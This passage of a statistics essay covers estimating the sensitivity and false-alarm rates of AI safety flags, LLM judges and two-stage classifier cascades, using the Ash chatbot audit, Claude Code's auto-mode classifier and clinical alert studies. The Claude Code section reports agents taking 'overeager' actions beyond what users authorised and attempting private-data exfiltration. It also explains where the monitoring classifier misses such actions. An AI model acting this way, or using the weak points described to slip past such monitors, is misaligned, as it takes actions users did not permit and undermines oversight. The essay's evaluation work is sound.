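Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, however. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became almost three times as wide as with the ordinary score, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample had very large weights. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision, was about 1% of the number of labels. They also add a small constant to every score so that every item has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for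 items that reviewers could never have seen.

### The audit of Ash

*Beyond Simulations* tried to measure misses in the mental-health chatbot Ash, where conversations about suicide or self-harm are rare. Ash has two safeguards. Its developer trained the chatbot to give crisis resources, such as the US suicide line's number. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with resources when it detects a risk. The researchers wanted to know how often both failed.

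The Ash study drew 20,000 random conversations, in two batches, from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM judge screened each conversation four times. Two psychologists then labelled each conversation that the judge had flagged but Ash's own classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
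| Positive verdicts required, out of four | 1 | 3 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Caught by Ash's classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers raised the judge's threshold for the second batch because the first had produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with.

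The classifier therefore missed at least 80 real cases, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number.

The study reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. The 800 include 264 in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they never read. The methods section defines the main measure differently, as the share of clinician-confirmed cases in which neither safeguard provided resources. By that definition the rate is 3 out of 80, or 3.8%, with an interval from 0.8% to 10.6%. This overstates the failure rate of the product as a whole, because it leaves out the real cases that the classifier caught. The number of real cases among the 456 unread conversations is unknown.

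#### The random sample of 600

The researchers also had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the verdicts of the judge or the classifier. This avoids verification bias altogether. The clinicians found six real cases. The judge flagged a conversation if at least three of its four verdicts were positive, and its results compared with the clinicians' as follows.

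| Measure of the LLM judge | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| Specificity | 589 of 594 | 99.2% | 98.1% to 99.7% |
| PPV | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 23% to 83% |

The specificity is well established, but the sensitivity is uncertain because a judge that misses four cases in ten would still catch six out of six about 5% of the time.

The sample also gives a rough idea of how well the classifier performs. At six cases in 600, we would expect about 200 in 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those, it caught at most 60%. If prevalence were 2.2%, the upper end of its interval, there would be about 430 cases, and the classifier could have caught up to 81%. Much of the protection therefore depends on the chatbot's own responses.

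#### How strong the safety claim is

The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six cases. By the rule of three, zero failures in 600 conversations puts the failure rate below 0.5% per conversation. But only about 1% of conversations involve a risk, so a chatbot that failed half of the users at risk would have a failure rate of 0.5% per conversation.

For users at risk, the evidence from the random sample is zero failures in six cases. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is 46%. (It is 39% with the one-sided limit that the rule of three uses.)

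The three failures in the larger audit suggest that the true rate is much lower than these limits. The researchers estimate 3 to 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations. They get the higher figure by dividing 3 by 54%, the lowest plausible sensitivity of the judge. This range treats the count of three as exact, although chance alone could produce three failures when the expected number is anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. It also assumes that the judge detects failures as readily as other cases, but the judge may well miss a conversation subtle enough to get past both the classifier and the chatbot. The six cases in the random sample can't be used to test that assumption because none of them was a failure.

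The audit is good evidence that the chatbot usually gives crisis resources when the classifier misses a risk the judge can recognise. It can't rule out a substantial share of missed cases among the conversations the judge considered safe. The results also apply only to users who agreed to share their data, and only to suicide and self-harm.

Four of the six authors, including the corresponding author, work for Slingshot AI, which develops Ash and supported a fifth author's research. But they publish the counts needed to check their rates, and they count all three failures against Ash despite describing mitigating circumstances in each.

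### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with a standard error of √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed proportion. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples, but for six out of six, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the method also does poorly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

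Two better methods start from the possible true rates. The *Wilson interval* includes every rate for which the observed proportion is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the rate itself implies:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval, which the Ash study uses, is instead based on the probability of each possible count. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, would be below 2.5%.

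| Count from the Ash sample | Familiar method | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 6 of 11 | 25% to 84% | 28% to 79% | 23% to 83% |
| 589 of 594 | 98.4% to 99.9% | 98.0% to 99.6% | 98.1% to 99.7% |
| 0 of 600 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.64% | 0% to 0.61% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, but not for every true rate. If the judge's true sensitivity were 60%, a Wilson interval based on six cases would exclude it about 9% of the time. An exact interval excludes the true rate at most 5% of the time, so it is safer when a product's approval depends on the lower limit. With hundreds of hazards, the choice of interval makes little difference.

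### How many outputs to read

To plan a study in which people read every sampled item, an evaluator can use Buderer's formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out. With *L* for the margin of error and *p* for the prevalence, the number of items is

*n* = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (*L*² × *p*)

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of five points, the numerator divided by *L*² is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, so the sample needs about 138 hazards. At 10% prevalence, that takes 1,383 items, the figure *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* gives for its patients. At 1% it takes nearly 14,000, and at 1 in 10,000 about 1.4 million. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives a requirement of 158 cases for an interval of the same width, which would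 raise the number of items at 1% prevalence to 15,800.

The Ash sample is therefore too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. It had six cases in 600 conversations, and the researchers would have needed about 23 times as many cases to reach a margin of five points.

Stratified reading reduces the number of outputs reviewers must read. In the example with a million outputs, reading 5,000 unflagged outputs chosen by score and 1,000 flagged ones chosen at random gives a margin of about five points, with 6,000 readings instead of 14,000. Without the score, sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately would save almost no reading, because the margin depends mainly on how many misses the reviewers find.

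### Several items from one conversation

These calculations all assume that the items are independent. But if a flag misses one user's coded language for self-harm, it will probably miss that user's next message too, so ten such messages provide little more information than one.

Suppose the 138 hazards come from 46 conversations with three each, and that the flag's results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. This multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. The 138 hazards then give as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from five percentage points to seven. If the flag always catches either all three hazards in a conversation or none of them, the 138 give as much information as 46 independent ones.

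A *clustered standard error* makes this adjustment from the data. It adds a term for every pair of items in the same conversation, and their total is positive if the flag was right about both items or wrong about both more often than expected by chance. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it were still unreliable in small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

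The simplest precaution is to sample users at random and take one conversation from each. In the Medicaid study, 2,000 messages came from 1,679 patients, so clustering by patient probably had little effect. The Ash researchers sampled conversations rather than users, so one user could have contributed several.

### Adding automatic labels to a few human ones

A language model can label the traffic that people have no time to read, and a small number of human labels can then correct its mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled items from its result on all items:

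estimate = judge's rate on all items − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled items

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the two sets of items are independent samples from the same population. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. However, the labelled items have to be a random sample of the traffic, so an assembled test set can't be used.

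The counts from the Ash audit show how it works. The judge gave at least three positive verdicts to 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. In the random sample, it did so for 1.8%, while the clinicians confirmed 1.0%. The PPI estimate of prevalence is therefore 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6%. Its standard error is 0.39 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.41 from the clinicians' labels alone. (The 600 conversations are part of the 20,000, but the overlap is small enough to ignore here.)

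A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.55, which lowers the estimate to 1.3% and the standard error to about 0.28 points. That would mean roughly 260 real cases, of which the classifier caught at most 70%. The weight is very uncertain because the judge flagged only 11 conversations in the sample.

The benefit of PPI++ depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With unlimited automatic labels, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the square is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

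For yes-or-no labels, this correlation is the Matthews coefficient, which for the flag in our running example is 0.82 at 20% prevalence and 0.36 at 1%. The squares are 0.67 and 0.13, so using the flag's software as the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by about two thirds at 20% prevalence and about an eighth at 1%. Without the adjusted weight, PPI at 1% prevalence would have about five times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

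Arawjo wrote software that applies these corrections to common statistical tests and does not report a result with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for a rare hazard, because at 1% prevalence, 15 random items contain no hazard 86% of the time. The paper's warning against running tests on uncorrected judge labels still applies. In one demonstration, labels from a judge with "substantial agreement" with people produced a highly significant difference that did not exist.

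To estimate a flag's misses, an evaluator would apply PPI to the unflagged outputs, using a different model as the judge. If the judge misses the same hazards as the flag, the estimate is still unbiased because people label a random sample. But the judge then adds almost no information, so the evaluator needs nearly as many human labels as without it.

#### Choosing which items people label

Basic PPI starts from a set of items that people have already labelled. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes *active inference*, in which the evaluator chooses which items people label. People label more of the items on which the judge seems unsure, and the evaluator weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, as Pinterest does.

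This works only if the judge's uncertainty is high on the cases it gets wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that active inference can clearly outperform random selection when the uncertainty scores are good, but gives noisy estimates and wide intervals when they are poor. Safety flags are difficult because the worst misses are often hazards that the software rates harmless with high confidence.

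*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares several ways to choose items. One selects only the items with the lowest confidence, so it never selects confident mistakes. Another samples in proportion to the predicted error but mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. This gives every item some chance of selection, so the weights can remove the bias.

That chance may still be tiny. In the example with a million outputs, spreading 10% of the 5,000 labels evenly over the 941,500 unflagged outputs means reviewing 500 of them. If the judge rated all 200 low-scoring hazards as almost certainly harmless, reviewers would have about a 10% chance of finding any of them. If they did find one, it would add nearly 1,900 misses to the estimate.

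## When a flag is followed by a second check

An operator who gets too many false alarms can send each flagged item to a second check, such as a slower classifier or a person, and block the item only if that check agrees. False alarms fall because a benign item is blocked only if both checks are wrong about it. Sensitivity also falls, because a hazard gets through if either check misses it.

### Multiplying the error rates

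Write Se₁ and Se₂ for the sensitivities of the two checks, and F₁ and F₂ for their false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent given the true label, then

sensitivity of both = Se₁ × Se₂

false-alarm rate of both = F₁ × F₂

Suppose the second check has the same rates as the running flag, 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarms. Together, the two have 81% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 hazards, the second check also flags 81 of the first one's 90 hits but only about 25 of its 495 false alarms. The PPV rises from 15.4% to 76.6% because, by Bayes' rule, the second check multiplies the odds again by its likelihood ratio of 18.

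A flag and a second check together can never be more sensitive than the less sensitive of the two. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rapid COVID-19 test (70% sensitivity, 97% specificity) followed by a laboratory test (90% sensitivity, 98% specificity). The combination has 63% sensitivity and 99.94% specificity. Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, it reduces false positives from 2,400 with the rapid test alone to 48, but misses 7,400 infections.

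Reversing the order of the tests would not change these results, but it would change how many samples the laboratory has to process. With the rapid test first, the laboratory processes 16,400 samples instead of 100,000, or 3,034 if only 0.05% of people are infected. For the same reason, safety systems start with the check that takes fewer resources.

(An operator who worries more about misses can stop an item if *either* check flags it. Two independent checks with the running flag's rates would then catch 99% of hazards and raise false alarms on 9.75% of benign items.)

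### When both checks err on the same items

Two checks often find the same items difficult. A harmless question about killing mosquitoes may alarm both of them, and coded language may get past both. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe how to allow for this with two correlations, ρ₊ between the two verdicts among hazards and ρ₋ between the two verdicts among benign items:

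sensitivity = Se₁Se₂ + ρ₊ √[Se₁(1 − Se₁) Se₂(1 − Se₂)]

false-alarm rate = F₁F₂ + ρ₋ √[F₁(1 − F₁) F₂(1 − F₂)]

For two checks with the running flag's rates, the results at 1% prevalence are as follows.

| ρ₊ (hazards) | ρ₋ (benign items) | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81% | 0.25% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.5% | 2.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 5% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 81% | 5% | 14.1% |
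| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.25% | 78.4% |

Correlation between the two checks helps on hazards, because the second check then adds few misses, but it hurts on benign items, because the second check repeats the first one's false alarms. When hazards are rare, the harm is much larger than the benefit. A moderate correlation of 0.5 in both groups removes most of the gain in PPV, and in the fourth row the pair does worse than a single check.

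Fanshawe and colleagues have data on 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer and the second for 111. With independent errors, about 11 patients would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results therefore raised the PPV only from 6.5% to 11.3%, when independence would have predicted about 40%. (Only ten patients had cancer, so the sensitivities behind these PPVs are rough.)

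To measure the overlap between the two checks, an evaluator has to run both on the same labelled items, because separate studies of each check cannot reveal it. The report should give the count for every combination of the two verdicts and the true label.

### The two-stage classifier in Claude Code

The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same language model judges the same input again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

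| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action is one where the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. The synthetic cases are attempts to send private data to an outside destination. In these tests, the second stage removed 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also 11% of its correct flags on overeager actions.

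The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a Wilson interval from 9% to 30%. For the synthetic cases, the interval runs from 4.4% to 7.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sets. A developer with only the synthetic cases would have expected a third as many misses. (No whole number of misses in 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

Anthropic does not report how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the published rates give the following results for a million actions.

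| | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 934 | 66 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17.2% |

The uncertainty about misses hardly affects the second PPV, which stays between 15% and 18.5% across the whole interval. The assumed prevalence affects it far more, since the PPV would be 2% if one action in 10,000 were dangerous and 68% if one in 100 were.

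The second stage prevents about 80,900 false alarms but adds 104 misses, or roughly 780 false alarms prevented per extra miss. If a false alarm only makes the agent retry once and a miss can delete a production database, the harm from the extra misses could outweigh the benefit. But false alarms also add up within a session, because auto mode stops and asks the user for help after three denials in a row or 20 in total. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 235 actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

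At the assumed prevalence, about one in 780 of the actions that the second stage releases is dangerous, compared with one in 13,900 of those that the first stage passes. Reviewers would therefore find misses about 18 times as fast by sampling the released actions, but they would also need to sample the passed actions to estimate the total number of misses.

#### How far the two stages share errors

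The stages use the same model and the same input, so they probably share many errors. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many, because the company does not publish error rates for the second stage alone. If the second stage would never flag a benign action that the first stage passes, its false-alarm rate by itself would be 0.4%. The first stage would then save computing time without preventing any false alarms.

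The design causes both stages to make some of the same errors. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier commands. Neither stage can therefore tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A second reading of the same words can easily repeat that mistake.

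#### Where the 52 cases came from

Anthropic collected the overeager actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that the employee approved and nobody noticed later. This verification bias probably makes the 17% miss rate too low, since the actions people notice tend to be more obvious. Anthropic also used its overeager actions to tune the first stage, which could lower the measured miss rates further.

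The 0.4% false-alarm rate may be slightly too high. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the blocked actions among the 10,000 were benign. If it treated all 10,000 as benign, and one in 1,000 was dangerous, about eight of the 40 supposed false alarms were correct blocks.

### A cascade for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic also uses two stages to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran this system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But 0.05% is the share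 of all traffic flagged, so the false-alarm rate is lower if any flags were correct. The second stage also cannot explain the whole drop, because Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design and 0.038% for a newer single-stage classifier.

### People as the second check

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve risky commands themselves, and many users still work that way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

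The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to rebuild the full two-by-two table.

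| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping a command only when both the classifier and the person flagged it would catch 137 of the 1,053, or 13.0%. Stopping it when either did would catch 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Both figures assume that people would behave the same way with the classifier in place. Someone who saw only the commands the classifier had flagged would see dangerous ones far more often, and might read more carefully.

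The table also supports the suspicion about the 52 overeager actions. The classifier missed 4.2% of the dangerous commands that testers stopped and 12.1% of those they approved. An evaluator who used only the commands that testers stopped would have estimated a miss rate of about 4% instead of 11%.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop. However, Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random, so the testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

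The experiment measured only sensitivity, so we can't tell from it whether the classifier is better than people at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which could have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic designed the comparison, and it also develops the classifier and was making it the default. I would still be surprised if these problems explained a gap of 75 percentage points in sensitivity.

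Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, a language model found serious harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, counting only harm the user had not explicitly requested. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, the auto mode figure would be lower if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if auto mode prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

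### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

In medicine, the second check is often the clinician who receives the alert. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model. The model read the patient's record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

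The expert panel, made up of six family physicians, gave these ratings to the advice that came with the 1,000 red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4%. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were among the 716 unjustified ones, 521 of the 805 decisions to depart from it would still be unjustified. The clinicians therefore seem to have discarded a good deal of useful advice.

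However, the panel's ratings do not measure the red alert's PPV, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician's original plan was acceptable and the alert was unnecessary. Reading the model's advice in order to rate it may also have influenced what the panel considered justified.

The trial did not show that the alerts protected patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the model's favour, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. The low rate of full compliance may partly explain the lack of a clear benefit, but the trial cannot isolate the effect of compliance because it only compared having the model with not having it.

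### What PPV does to attention

People who work with an alarm seldom know its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that people can learn the PPV from experience, because they see how often an alarm turns out to be real. A low PPV can then reduce the share of hazards they act on, even if the alarm catches nearly all of them.

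Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

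If reviewers did this and could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would act on a share of hazards equal to the flag's sensitivity multiplied by its PPV. For the running flag at 1% prevalence, that is 0.90 × 0.154, or 14%. With a second independent check before the reviewers, it is 0.81 × 0.766, or 62%. Adding an automatic check could therefore lead people to act on more hazards, even though the check misses some.

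This calculation is too pessimistic for reviewers who can read the flagged item. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 people, using alarms with PPVs from 10% to 90%. When people had no way to check an alarm, most of them ignored a substantial number of alarms once the PPV was 50% or lower. Letting people check alarms against other data greatly reduced this, even when checking took more effort, though the benefit depended on how much other work they had. A safety reviewer with the full conversation on screen is more like the people who could check, if the queue leaves enough time to read it.

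Hospital studies suggest a similar effect outside the laboratory. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward required no action. The researchers estimated how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, depending on how many of these unnecessary alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

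| Unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse may respond slowly because several patients need attention at once. The difference between the lower two rows could also be due to chance.

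Many of the unnecessary alarms were accurate. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 12.9% required action. A safety flag can have the same problem if reviewers never act on many of the items that the policy counts as hazards. Its PPV would be high, but reviewers would still learn to ignore it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied why doctors and nurse practitioners ignore alerts. They analysed more than a million reminders, such as those for vaccinations or overdue tests, that 112 clinicians in New York received. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of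 patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from their introduction and found that acceptance did not steadily decline over the months. The comparison between clinicians is observational, but it suggests a simple measure that an operator could test, which is to combine repeated flags on the same conversation into one before they reach a reviewer.
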